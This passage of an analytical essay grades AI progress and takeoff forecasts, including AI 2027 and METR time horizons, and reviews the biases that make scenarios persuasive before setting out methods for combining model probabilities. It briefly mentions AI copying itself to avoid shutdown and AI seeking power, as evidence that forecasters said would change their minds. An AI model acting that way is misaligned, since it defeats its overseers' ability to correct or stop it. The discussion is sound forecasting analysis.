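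The panel also forecast METR's time horizon, this time for tasks AI completes 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Most of the rise experts expected over eight months had appeared in less than three weeks. The jump partly reflects when METR published the measurement, but over seven months remained for the record to rise further.

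The same survey covered artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such an AI exists before 2100. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. Because the 2050 median assumes agreement before 2100, the experts' figures imply only about a 40% chance by 2050. The wording also matters because the forecasts are about what panellists will agree on. titotal, the critic of the *AI 2027* timelines model, found an error involving this kind of wording in the panel's first report, which the Forecasting Research Institute corrected.

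The panel's errors on benchmarks are a reason to move its 2050 forecast earlier, but they do not show how far. A forecaster can expect high benchmark scores soon and still expect general AI to take decades if they think benchmarks are a poor guide to real work. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* identifies this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a researcher who has argued for multi-decade timelines.

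Epoch AI scored 421 people's forecasts of where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most had heard of the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or social media, and half of them expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Unlike the expert panel, they did not consistently underestimate progress on benchmarks.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
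| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

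Revenue was the largest surprise. The survey gave forecasters an outdated starting figure, but even tripling the correct figure would have given only about $19 billion. People who expected very capable AI by 2030 were slightly less accurate overall than those who expected it later, but the difference could be chance.

### The AI 2027 authors' grades

A detailed scenario makes many predictions that its authors can check early. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means that progress kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it went half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65, and the team judged most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 to be on schedule.

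The individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. In the story, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%, a rise of about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The leading company was at most two months ahead of its rivals, compared with three to nine months in the story.

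The overall grade also depends on the averaging method. The team averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they considered less informative than measures of ability. Averaging all 15 predictions equally would have given 75%, and their median was 84%. The team's choice lowered its own grade, so it does not look self-serving.

The most disputed result was the 17% pace for uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up AI research. Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, argued that uplift was the most important part of the forecast and that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmarks and data centres. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that they had lowered their estimate of early-2025 uplift, and that uplift had since grown about as fast as they expected.

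Both descriptions can be true. Suppose a team believes that AI speeds up research by 20% in April and predicts 40% by December, but later decides that the real figures were 3% and 23%. The speed-up rose by 20 percentage points, as predicted, but finished only 3 points above the original starting estimate, so its pace is 15% (3 of the predicted 20 points). The team predicted the rate of improvement correctly but overestimated the level. The level matters a great deal for takeoff because it determines how far AI still has to go before it automates the work, yet it is poorly measured. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites a METR study that found coding speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times, probably an underestimate, and an Anthropic staff survey that averaged 4 times.

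In August 2026, the same *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the estimated pace from 65% to roughly 70–90%, and Kokotajlo used about 75% in his own forecast. Some of the increase is real, since AI companies' revenue had pulled further ahead of the story. But the August grading also left out older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores on which the story had done badly. Because the two grades cover different sets of questions, the increase overstates how much events caught up with the story.

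The same update reported that the story's account of coding automation in early 2026 had held up very well, but its account of mid-2026 had not. China's government had not merged the country's AI projects, and leading American companies had not become as secure as the story described. The largest numerical error was in how much the public would care about AI.

According to a note now in *AI 2027*, its authors' median forecasts were later than 2027, so they expected events to fall behind the story more often than not. Progress at 75% of the story's pace is therefore closer to what they believed than to a failed forecast.

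### Gradings by other people

The authors chose the measures, estimated several of the outcomes and decided how to average them, so outside evaluations are valuable even when they assess different forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it too. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, since developments they expected in six months took between six and 18. Todd is not neutral, having argued in 2025 that general AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he reports that his own numbers were also too low.

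The writer Ramez Naam is less favourable to the fast forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he draws on data about how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research than *AI 2027* or extensions of METR's chart would suggest, and that the gap grew between June and October 2026. He had little comparable data from Anthropic. Both his finding and Todd's could be right if AI has improved faster than most people expected, but benchmarks exaggerate how much of that improvement carries over to messy work.

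*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) independently grades the major predictions in a similar forecast, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, which predicted general AI by 2027. It rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The one rated clearly wrong was that freely available models would fade.

### Pace before takeoff and speed during it

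AI has not yet fully automated coding, so no forecast of the time from automated coder to superintelligence can be graded yet. All the forecasts graded so far cover a period when people still did much of the research. One reader of Second Thoughts complained that *AI 2027* is two stories, an ordinary one up to early 2027 and a sudden leap afterwards, and that success with the first does not imply the second. The complaint is fair, because the leap depends on the returns to software R&D, the initial speed-up and the distance to superintelligence, and the 2025 predictions tested none of these directly.

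Two forecasters can have the same record on the pace of AI progress and still disagree about whether it will accelerate. In the earlier example of the software loop, curves with growth exponents of 0.8 and 1.2 differed by only about 5% after one year, although one later slowed and the other diverged. A forecaster could also predict the automated coder three years too early and still be right that superintelligence follows within months.

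Second Thoughts originally said that the predictions of the rival views of AI do not diverge until very strong AI arrives. Lifland objected that some evidence should appear earlier, though it would need careful interpretation, and Second Thoughts changed the wording to say they do not diverge "much". The disagreement is now about how informative the early evidence will be.

The project's own method does not fully separate when takeoff starts from how long it lasts. In February it slowed the whole scenario, including the takeoff, to 65% of its original speed. A takeoff that originally lasted all of 2027 then runs from late 2027 to mid-2029, or about 18 months. At 75% it would last 16 months, and at 90% just over 13, so under any of the grades it would last more than a year. But the record does not show that the time before takeoff and the takeoff itself must stretch by the same factor. A shortage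 of chips might delay the start without making automated AI researchers any less productive once they exist.

In August the authors raised their grade for pace, but they also changed their model to include the time needed to train each new AI, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. A reader who followed only the grade would have concluded that the whole forecast had become better supported.

Expectations changed again in the autumn, after a new METR report. On 10 November the AI Futures Project (2026) published an update titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that forecasts should move earlier but worried that some people were overreacting. He put the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. These forecasts are too new to count towards anyone's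 record.

### Errors in opposite directions

Broad panels of forecasters predicted slower AI progress than has occurred, while *AI 2027*, the best-known single scenario, predicted faster progress. The panels spread probability over many outcomes, but this did not protect them because their members shared the same low expectations. People who use these forecasts should move the panels' dates for AI milestones earlier and the dates in *AI 2027* later. On METR's 80% time horizon, which both forecast, the faster forecast has been more accurate so far. The AI Futures Project found that progress was 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation that matched the scenario's dates, but only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty graph the project had first published.

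Forecasts that rest on one number can also be too slow. In an older forecast, the researcher Ajeya Cotra used the computing power that transformative AI would need to estimate when it would arrive. According to Scott Alexander's review, she was close on spending and on the price of computing, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, mainly on the evidence of one paper about an easy task. Alexander puts the true rate at 200%. Over five years, the first rate gives roughly a fourfold improvement and the second more than 240-fold. Since a single-mechanism forecast can be too fast or too slow, a weak estimate in one is a reason to be more uncertain, but not automatically a reason to expect a slower takeoff.

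These corrections apply to dates, and applying them to takeoff speed requires a separate argument. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that an automated coder arrives by 2030 and a 25% chance that, if it does, superintelligence follows within a year. The chance of a fast takeoff that starts by 2030 is then 10%. If she raises the 40% to 60% after checking past forecasts of the pace of AI progress, that chance rises to 15%, but she has no reason to change the 25% until she learns something about the strength of the feedback loop.

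## Telling a persuasive forecast from an accurate one

Few readers of a takeoff forecast know its author's forecasting record, so most judge the forecast by how convincing it is. Good evidence makes a forecast convincing, but so do a confident author, a vivid story and a page of equations. Experiments show that added detail can raise people's estimates of how likely an outcome is without giving them new evidence.

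### Confidence and fame

In Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts, better-known experts tended to be less accurate. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* describes this correlation as mild. It was the strongest among a group of background factors that included education and experience, but none of the group's correlations with accuracy were statistically significant. Fame is therefore very weak evidence against any particular forecast.

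Tetlock explained the pattern in a radio interview with Knowledge at Wharton. He imagined a producer choosing between two experts on Saudi Arabia. One tells a confident story about a coming fundamentalist coup. The other weighs the sources of instability against the forces holding the country together and concludes that little will probably change. The producer picks the first. Tetlock said such confident storytellers are, on average, worse forecasters. When the experts in his study were 90% sure of something, it happened about 70% of the time.

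Editors who choose forecasters for their boldness would distort what the public hears even if famous forecasters were as accurate as everyone else. Suppose ten equally well-informed people estimate the probability of a fast takeoff, and their answers range from 5% to 70%, with a median of 25%. The public hears only the 70% estimate if editors interview the boldest forecaster, or the 70% and 5% estimates if they want a debate. Readers can partly correct for this by looking for forecasts that attracted little attention.

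### How detail raises estimates

Adding an event to a forecast can never make it more probable, but it often makes it seem so. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) told 142 students about Linda, an outspoken and very bright woman who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it. The description fits a feminist much better than a bank teller, and the students apparently judged probability by fit.

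The mistake was hard to remove. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students which claim they would bet on to win $10, 56% still chose the feminist bank teller. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% rated the longer claim as more likely. Knowing the subject did not help much either, since doctors made the same mistake about patients' symptoms 91% of the time.

Tversky and Kahneman also tested forecasts with 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, at a 1982 forecasting conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high, even though two events together can't be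 more likely than one of them alone. The analysts made a similar mistake about oil, and 245 students made one about a flood.

| Event in 1983 | Average estimate for the event alone | Average estimate with a cause added |
|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations (cause: Russia invades Poland) | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% (cause: prices rise dramatically) | 0.22% | 0.36% |
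| Flood drowns over 1,000 people in North America (cause: Californian earthquake) | 2.2% | 3.1% |

The causal link seems to matter more than the extra detail. In another experiment, 58% of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the age and the heart attack belonged to two unrelated men, only 29% made the mistake. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people naturally estimate how likely the effect is if the cause happens, and that this higher number raises their estimate of both happening.

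In Tversky and Kahneman's problems about crimes, adding a motive tended to raise people's estimates of a crime's probability when the motive explained the act, seemed fairly likely and was not obvious. Scenario writers look for causes like this. In *AI 2027*, China's theft of the leading company's AI explains why the company is so reluctant to slow down. Including the theft makes the scenario less probable, even though it makes the story more coherent.

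Each analyst in the forecasting experiments saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves. The analysts who read about Poland got an idea that the others may have missed, so the lower estimate could have been the mistaken one. This does not explain the Linda result, because those students compared both claims directly. Detail can therefore mislead, but it can also tell a reader about a route they had overlooked. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome was feasible, but objected to using them as the main way to estimate its probability.

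The wording of the question may matter too. Collins reports in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* that the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues many such errors disappear when people are asked about frequencies instead of probabilities. If he is right, readers can guard against these errors by asking, for example, how many of 100 possible futures contain a given event.

### Listing the ways an event could happen

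A forecaster can also make an outcome seem more likely by listing the ways it could happen. Tversky and Koehler (1994) call this unpacking in *Support Theory*. People rate death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" as more likely than death from "natural causes", although both descriptions cover the same deaths. Unpacking the alternatives to an outcome makes that outcome seem less likely.

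Tversky and Koehler tested whether people were treating the researchers' examples as hints. They asked each participant to estimate the percentage of couples whose number of children equaled the last digit of the participant's phone number. The digit could not be a hint, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

Either side of the takeoff debate can sway a reader's estimate without meaning to, by listing reasons for its view. A reader who has just seen a list of three feedback loops will probably find fast takeoff more likely than one who has just seen a list of chip shortages, long training runs and safety reviews. Lists are still useful because they can correct an estimate that was too low because the reader had forgotten something. It is better to list both the routes to a fast takeoff and the obstacles to it, in similar detail, before giving a number.

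### Tetlock's scenario exercises

Tetlock's political experts made worse forecasts after he had them consider several contrasting scenarios, even though this might seem a good way to avoid being carried away by one. *Mind Wide Open*, a blog post first published by Econlib (2006), describes the exercises, in which the experts imagined many possible futures for the Japanese economy and many ways Canada might break up. Before the exercise, each expert's probabilities added up to about 100%. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%. The experts had raised their estimates for events that did not happen.

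*Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that hedgehogs dismissed scenarios that did not fit their theories, and that their scores stayed the same. Foxes took the scenarios seriously, gave too much probability to too many of them and became less accurate. Foxes who specialised in the subject were the most prone to this error, perhaps because they knew enough to make each story plausible.

The hedgehogs' resistance was useful in these exercises, but it is a poor general defence, because someone who rejects claims that undermine their own theories would dismiss a correct warning as readily as a far-fetched one. Tetlock (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, found that experts with a strong need for firm, simple answers rejected claims that history had nearly gone differently when those claims undermined their theories.

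A total of 158% is easy to notice, and dividing every probability by 1.58 brings it back to 100%, so an estimate of 40% becomes about 25%. But the exercise may have raised the probabilities of the most vivid outcomes the most, and this division would leave them too high relative to the rest. The Good Judgment Project taught some of its volunteers to imagine new futures while keeping their total at 100%.

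Two exercises with political experts count against assuming that more scenarios will produce better probability estimates, though they don't prove that scenarios always harm judgement. Officials who read the Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios could overestimate how likely each one is.

### How a single mechanism persuades

A forecast based on one mechanism has few vivid details, but its simplicity can make it persuasive. The idea that AI will improve AI is easy to understand and seems to explain everything that follows. Equations make the argument look even stronger, because anyone who accepts the equation and its inputs has to accept the result. But the result is only as reliable as the inputs. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of r, the returns to software R&D, comes from one measurement and five adjustments, so it could be wrong even though the arithmetic is correct.

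Simplicity can also hide how much a forecast assumes. A scenario lists its events, so readers can doubt them one at a time. A single-mechanism forecast such as "AI will speed up AI research until it reaches superintelligence" sounds like one claim, but it leads to a fast takeoff only if there is enough computing power for experiments, no long pause and a small enough distance to superintelligence. Readers who accept the central idea may stop looking for these conditions. Tetlock and Lebow (2017), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found a similar tendency among experts strongly committed to a general law of history, who were more likely to reject the suggestion that events they had already explained could have turned out differently.

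After the *AI 2027* team published its numerical forecasts, one critic worried that some readers would find the conclusion crazy but feel unable to argue with pages of numbers that looked like serious research. One of the modellers replied that he shared the concern, and that he had tried to make clear how rough and uncertain the model was but could perhaps have added more warnings. He denied that the model assumed a software explosion. Many of its simulations contained none, readers could enter their own numbers and get a probability below 50%, and the 90th percentile for superintelligence was later than 2100.

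His reply shows that the model allowed for several outcomes. It does less to answer the worry about deference, because a reader overawed by the numbers is unlikely to change them, and changing them leaves the model's structure in place. Another reader argued that the conclusion depends largely on basic assumptions, such as whether AI could massively expand chip production, so checking those would be more useful than refining the ranges.

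The evidence that mathematics has this effect is weaker than the evidence about stories, because Tversky and Kahneman's experiments didn't test equations. A model also has a clear advantage over a story, since a critic can find the exact step that is wrong, as titotal did with the accelerating curve.

### Two attempts to persuade opponents

A forecast backed by strong evidence should persuade at least some careful opponents who have time to examine it. Two projects tested this with forecasts of the risk of a catastrophe, but not of the speed of takeoff.

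The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament paid participants for persuading others. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, few participants, even among the most active, changed their minds during the months of debate. The median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance, compared with 1% from the median superforecaster, and the two groups disagreed most about AI.

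Several participants partly blamed the format for the lack of agreement. They debated in written comment threads, and one recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting most of his reasoning in the meantime. Another wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. Many experts also left early, and one commenter put the dropout rates at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. The lack of agreement may therefore reflect poor conditions for debate as much as weak arguments.

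The second project offered better conditions. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together 22 people for eight weeks in 2023, with video calls as well as written discussion. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. The 11 concerned participants were all specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other members of the effective altruism community. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

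| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

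The gap between the groups' forecasts of catastrophe narrowed slightly, but many participants said their forecasts had changed for reasons unrelated to the arguments. Misunderstanding explains little of the gap, since each group could summarise the other's case well. Both groups also thought very capable AI would probably arrive this century, but they disagreed about what would happen next, including how long AI would take to go far beyond human ability, whether it would develop dangerous goals and how well society would respond.

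Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups which events by 2030 would most change their minds. The sceptics wanted to see real demonstrations of danger, such as AI seeking power in harmful ways or the development of new lethal technologies. The concerned group cared more about progress in alignment research, which tries to give AI the goals its developers intend. Near-term economic effects and many advances in AI's abilities mattered little to either group.

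One of the few questions that mattered to both groups was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but they expected the answer to close only about 1.2 percentage points of a 22.7-point gap, or roughly 5%. Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds. That could be sensible, since peers may notice good evidence first, but if everyone waits for everyone else, a group can hold on to a view long after the evidence has stopped supporting it.

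The concerned group was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics doubted that such arguments were useful for forecasting, and assumed that the world usually changes slowly. One reader of the study suggested that this difference follows from the positions themselves, because anyone who predicts a break with the past needs an argument for it, while a sceptic can point to the past. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that when an argument fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records, that is a strong sign that it is bad.

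Superforecasters badly underestimated AI progress in the 2022 tournament, which weakens that reply. Their resistance to an argument for fast takeoff is some evidence against it, but weaker evidence than their resistance to an argument about an election would be.

### How readers received AI 2027

*AI 2027* reached many more people than either project. Eli Lifland told the AXRP podcast that the attention it received was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He thought Scott Alexander's engaging rewrite was probably a large part of its success. Engaging writing tends to attract more readers, but it does not change how likely the forecast is to be right.

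Readers focused on the year 2027 more than the team had expected, partly because it was in the title. Some were annoyed that it was not the authors' median forecast. When the AI Futures Project later published a model using Lifland's estimates, journalists attributed the estimates to Daniel Kokotajlo because he was better known, even though a label beside the graphs named Lifland. The project responded by showing Kokotajlo's estimates on the front page.

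Lifland gave several reasons for writing a concrete story. People often mentioned an AI takeover without working out how it might happen, a specific account gave others something to build on or reject, and it made the subject feel more real than an abstract argument would. The first two reasons have more to do with accuracy, because a vague forecast is hard to criticise or grade. The third is about the story's persuasiveness, which the conjunction experiments give readers reason to be wary of.

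Events have only partly supported that defence. The authors could grade their specific predictions, but the criticism that led to the largest corrections concerned the timelines model rather than the story. Few writers have tested the story against an equally detailed rival, and Lifland was disappointed by how few good alternative scenarios and other follow-up works appeared, given how many people had read the original.

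### Tests for readers

The most useful test is to restate a forecast without its story or equations, keeping its main quantities. *AI 2027* becomes the claim that AI will automate coding and speed up research enough to reach superintelligence in about a year, and that nobody will impose a long pause. A fast-takeoff forecast from Davidson and Houlden's model becomes the claim that once AI can replace human researchers, software will improve several times faster, for long enough to reach superintelligence within a year. These claims are nearly the same. Someone who gives the first 50% and the second 20%, but cannot name the evidence that justifies the difference, is probably responding to the presentation.

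It helps to write down a probability before and after reading a forecast, with the reasons for any change. An overlooked feedback loop or a new measurement of how much AI speeds up research is a good reason to change the probability, but the invented name of an AI company is not.

Readers can check whether detail has inflated their estimates by counting futures. Out of 100 possible futures in which an automated coder exists, they can estimate how many contain superintelligence within a year, and in how many of those China also steals the leading company's AI. The second number cannot be larger than the first. It then helps to divide all 100 futures among fast takeoff, slower takeoff and no takeoff, so that raising the estimate for a vivid outcome means lowering the estimate for another.

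Small probabilities need another check because the estimate can depend on the format in which people give it. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public about extinction, asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages lowered the estimates by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute thought the effect was probably smaller among experts and superforecasters. Still, anyone who gives a fast takeoff a 1% chance should ask whether they would also have said 1 in 100, because if "1 in 10,000" feels just as natural, they have not settled on a probability.

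## Combining the forecasts into one probability

After examining several takeoff forecasts and discounting what makes them persuasive but no more likely to be true, a reader still has to combine them into one probability. The forecasts measure different things, some leave out their authors' doubts, and several come from the same people. Following the steps below in order lets the reader deal with these problems separately.

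1. Put every forecast in terms of the same quantity.
2. Separate the probability that a model gives from the chance that the model is right.
3. Make an explicit forecast for the case in which the model is wrong.
4. Combine the two.
5. Vary each input within a reasonable range and see how far the answer moves.

### One quantity for every forecast

In the running example, we want the probability of a fast takeoff (one that takes less than a year), given that an automated coder arrives. Eli Lifland's 30% is already an estimate of this probability. Davidson and Houlden's simulation gives roughly 60% if superintelligence is three years of ordinary progress away and 20% if it is ten, so a reader also has to estimate that distance. Someone who thinks the two distances are equally likely gets 40%.

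The forecasts also have to assume the same conditions. Davidson and Houlden assume that nobody pauses. If there is a 20% chance of a long pause, and such a pause would rule out a fast takeoff, the 40% chance of a fast takeoff falls to 32%.

Some forecasts can't be converted without much more work. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's 50%, 75% and 90% are probabilities of acceleration, not of a fast takeoff, and the Centre for Future Generations gives no probabilities for its scenarios.

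It also matters whether a number comes straight from a model or is the forecaster's overall view. In a comment on GiveWell's essay *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), the researcher Carl Shulman observed that people often don't make clear which they mean. Davidson and Houlden's 60% comes from a model whose specific numbers they distrust. Lifland's 30% is his overall view and already allows for things his model omits, so multiplying it by the chance that his model is right would count his doubts twice.

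### Why a model's output needs a discount

The result of a calculation cannot be more certain than the calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a standard formula of probability. Let X be the event and A the claim that the argument about it is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of X if the argument is sound, and ¬A means that it is flawed. A published estimate supplies only P(X|A).

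Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening when the argument is flawed, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Accounting for the chance of a flawed argument also lowers very high estimates.

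Ord and colleagues apply this to a particle collider safety study that put the yearly chance of a particular disaster below two in a billion. The study's argument had about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, over a million times larger than the estimate. The collider had run for five years before two other researchers found a gap in the safety argument.

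For moderate probabilities, Ord and colleagues expect the correction for a possible flaw in the argument to be small, perhaps turning 10% into 10.001%, but that assumes a flaw is very unlikely. Models of takeoff are much less reliable than arguments in particle physics, so the correction can be large even when the model gives a moderate probability.

A model here needs only to be adequate, which Ord and colleagues define as predicting the relevant features as precisely as the question requires. Newton's mechanics is adequate for many purposes, though it is not exactly true. The equation for the software feedback loop could be adequate even though software will never improve infinitely, but it would be inadequate if a shortage of chips stalled progress in the first few months.

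Ord and colleagues divide the possible failures into three parts, which helps in estimating how likely a model is to be right.

| Part | A past failure | A possible failure in the loop model |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it | A theory of growth based on human researchers may not describe AI research |
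| Model | A 1954 nuclear test released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because its designers neglected a reaction in one ingredient | Extra AI labour may replace experiments less well than the equation assumes |
| Calculation | NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because two pieces of software used different units | The simulation's code may contain a mistake, as the *AI 2027* timelines model did |

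A reader might give the theory a 70% chance of being adequate, the model a 55% chance of being adequate if the theory is, and the calculation a 90% chance of being correct. Multiplying these gives about 35%. One reason to go as low as 90% is a check, cited by Ord and colleagues, that found flaws in about 11% of statistical results in papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. However, most of those flaws were rounding and copying errors, many of which would not change a paper's conclusion.

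### The running example

The running example uses stipulated numbers, chosen to show the method rather than to estimate the real chance of a fast takeoff. If the loop model is right, a fast takeoff has a probability of 0.8. Otherwise it has a probability of 0.15. The model weight, w, is the probability that the model's structure is right enough to rely on. The formula becomes

P(fast takeoff) = 0.8w + 0.15(1 − w)

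| Model weight w | Part from the model being right | Part from the model being wrong | Probability of a fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.0975 | About 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.075 | 0.475 |

The middle result of 0.38 reflects uncertainty about which of two very different forecasts to believe. It does not mean that takeoff will probably proceed at a middling speed. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt made a similar point in the comments on the GiveWell essay: when two models give sharply different answers with high confidence, it is sensible to conclude that one of them is badly wrong, rather than that the truth lies halfway between.

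The weight also limits how far better simulations can move the combined probability. If w is 0.35, raising the model's output from 0.8 to 1 would raise the combined probability only from 0.38 to 0.45. The same limit applies to a sceptic. If a model built around the shortage of chips gives a fast takeoff a 1% chance, and the sceptic is 70% sure of that model and would put the chance at 30% if it were wrong, the combined probability is almost 10%.

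### A forecast for when the model is wrong

A flaw in the argument for a fast takeoff does not show that takeoff will be slow, so the 0.15 needs its own justification. A good way to find one is to list the ways the model could fail and what would probably follow from each failure. These stipulated figures produce 0.15.

| If the loop model is wrong, because... | Share of these cases | Chance of a fast takeoff | Contribution |
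|---|---|---|---|
| Chips or experiments limit progress more than it assumes | 50% | 4% | 0.02 |
| AI finds a much better way to make progress than it includes | 20% | 50% | 0.10 |
| Something happens that nobody has modelled | 30% | 10% | 0.03 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.15 |

Most of the 0.15 comes from the possibility that the model is too conservative. Someone who considered only the obstacles would miss this possibility and set the figure too low.

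A second argument can reduce the uncertainty left by the first if it does not depend on the same assumptions. Ord and colleagues describe a study of whether the Large Hadron Collider could create dangerous black holes. The study's first argument is that such black holes would decay. If that is wrong, a second argument about how they would lose electric charge applies, and if that fails too, observations of old stars limit how fast they could grow. Takeoff has fewer good backup arguments, because the two chip loops are too slow to add much to a forecast of less than a year.

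### Which input matters most

The next table varies one input at a time and keeps the others at 0.35, 0.8 and 0.15. The ranges are stipulated too.

| Input | Range tested | Probability of a fast takeoff | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weight w | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.28 to 0.475 | 0.195 |
| Forecast if the model is wrong | 0.05 to 0.30 | 0.31 to 0.475 | 0.16 |
| Forecast if the model is right | 0.65 to 0.90 | 0.325 to 0.41 | 0.09 |

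The model weight, w, affects the combined probability most, followed by the forecast for when the model is wrong. Each increase of 0.1 in w adds 0.065 to the combined probability because the two forecasts are 0.65 apart. If the forecasts were 0.4 and 0.3, the same increase would add only 0.01, and there would be little reason to debate whether the model is right.

Modellers usually put most of their effort into the forecast that assumes their model is right, which is the input that matters least in this example. A reader would learn more by checking whether thinking can replace experiments than by running the simulation with finer settings.

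The combined probability is 0.17 if all three inputs are at the bottom of their ranges and 0.60 if all three are at the top. A forecaster who reports 0.38 should also report that spread, so readers can see how easily the number could change.

### Averages, medians and log odds

The mixture formula is a weighted average of probabilities. It suits models whose assumptions conflict, so that at most one model can be right. Combining several people's opinions is a different problem, because each person may know something the others don't.

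One alternative is to average log odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 80% is odds of 4 to 1. The forecaster takes the logarithm of each forecast's odds, averages the logarithms, and converts the result back into a probability. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers a person who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and does not know which to trust. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%, while averaging the log odds gives about 3.2%. The essay favours averaging the probabilities, which gives the correct answer if one expert is right and each is equally likely to be.

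In the running example, with w at 0.35, averaging log odds gives 34% instead of 38%, a small difference. But if the forecast for when the model is wrong were 0.1% instead of 15%, averaging log odds would give 1.8%. That cannot be right, because the 35% chance that the model is correct, multiplied by its forecast of 80%, is already 28%.

Averaging log odds makes more sense than averaging probabilities when each forecaster has considered all the arguments and a tiny probability reflects real evidence. Suppose one forecaster gives a fast takeoff 30% and another, who has inside knowledge, gives it 1%. If the second forecaster learns something that lowers her estimate to 0.1%, the average of the probabilities moves only from 15.5% to about 15%, while averaging log odds moves the result from 6% to 2%. But if her 0.1% comes from overconfidence, the same sensitivity can make the combined forecast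 too low.

The median limits the effect of a few extreme forecasts, so it is useful for combining many forecasts of unknown quality. It works badly for combining two models. In the running example, the weighted median is 0.15 for every w below 0.5 and jumps to 0.8 once w passes 0.5.

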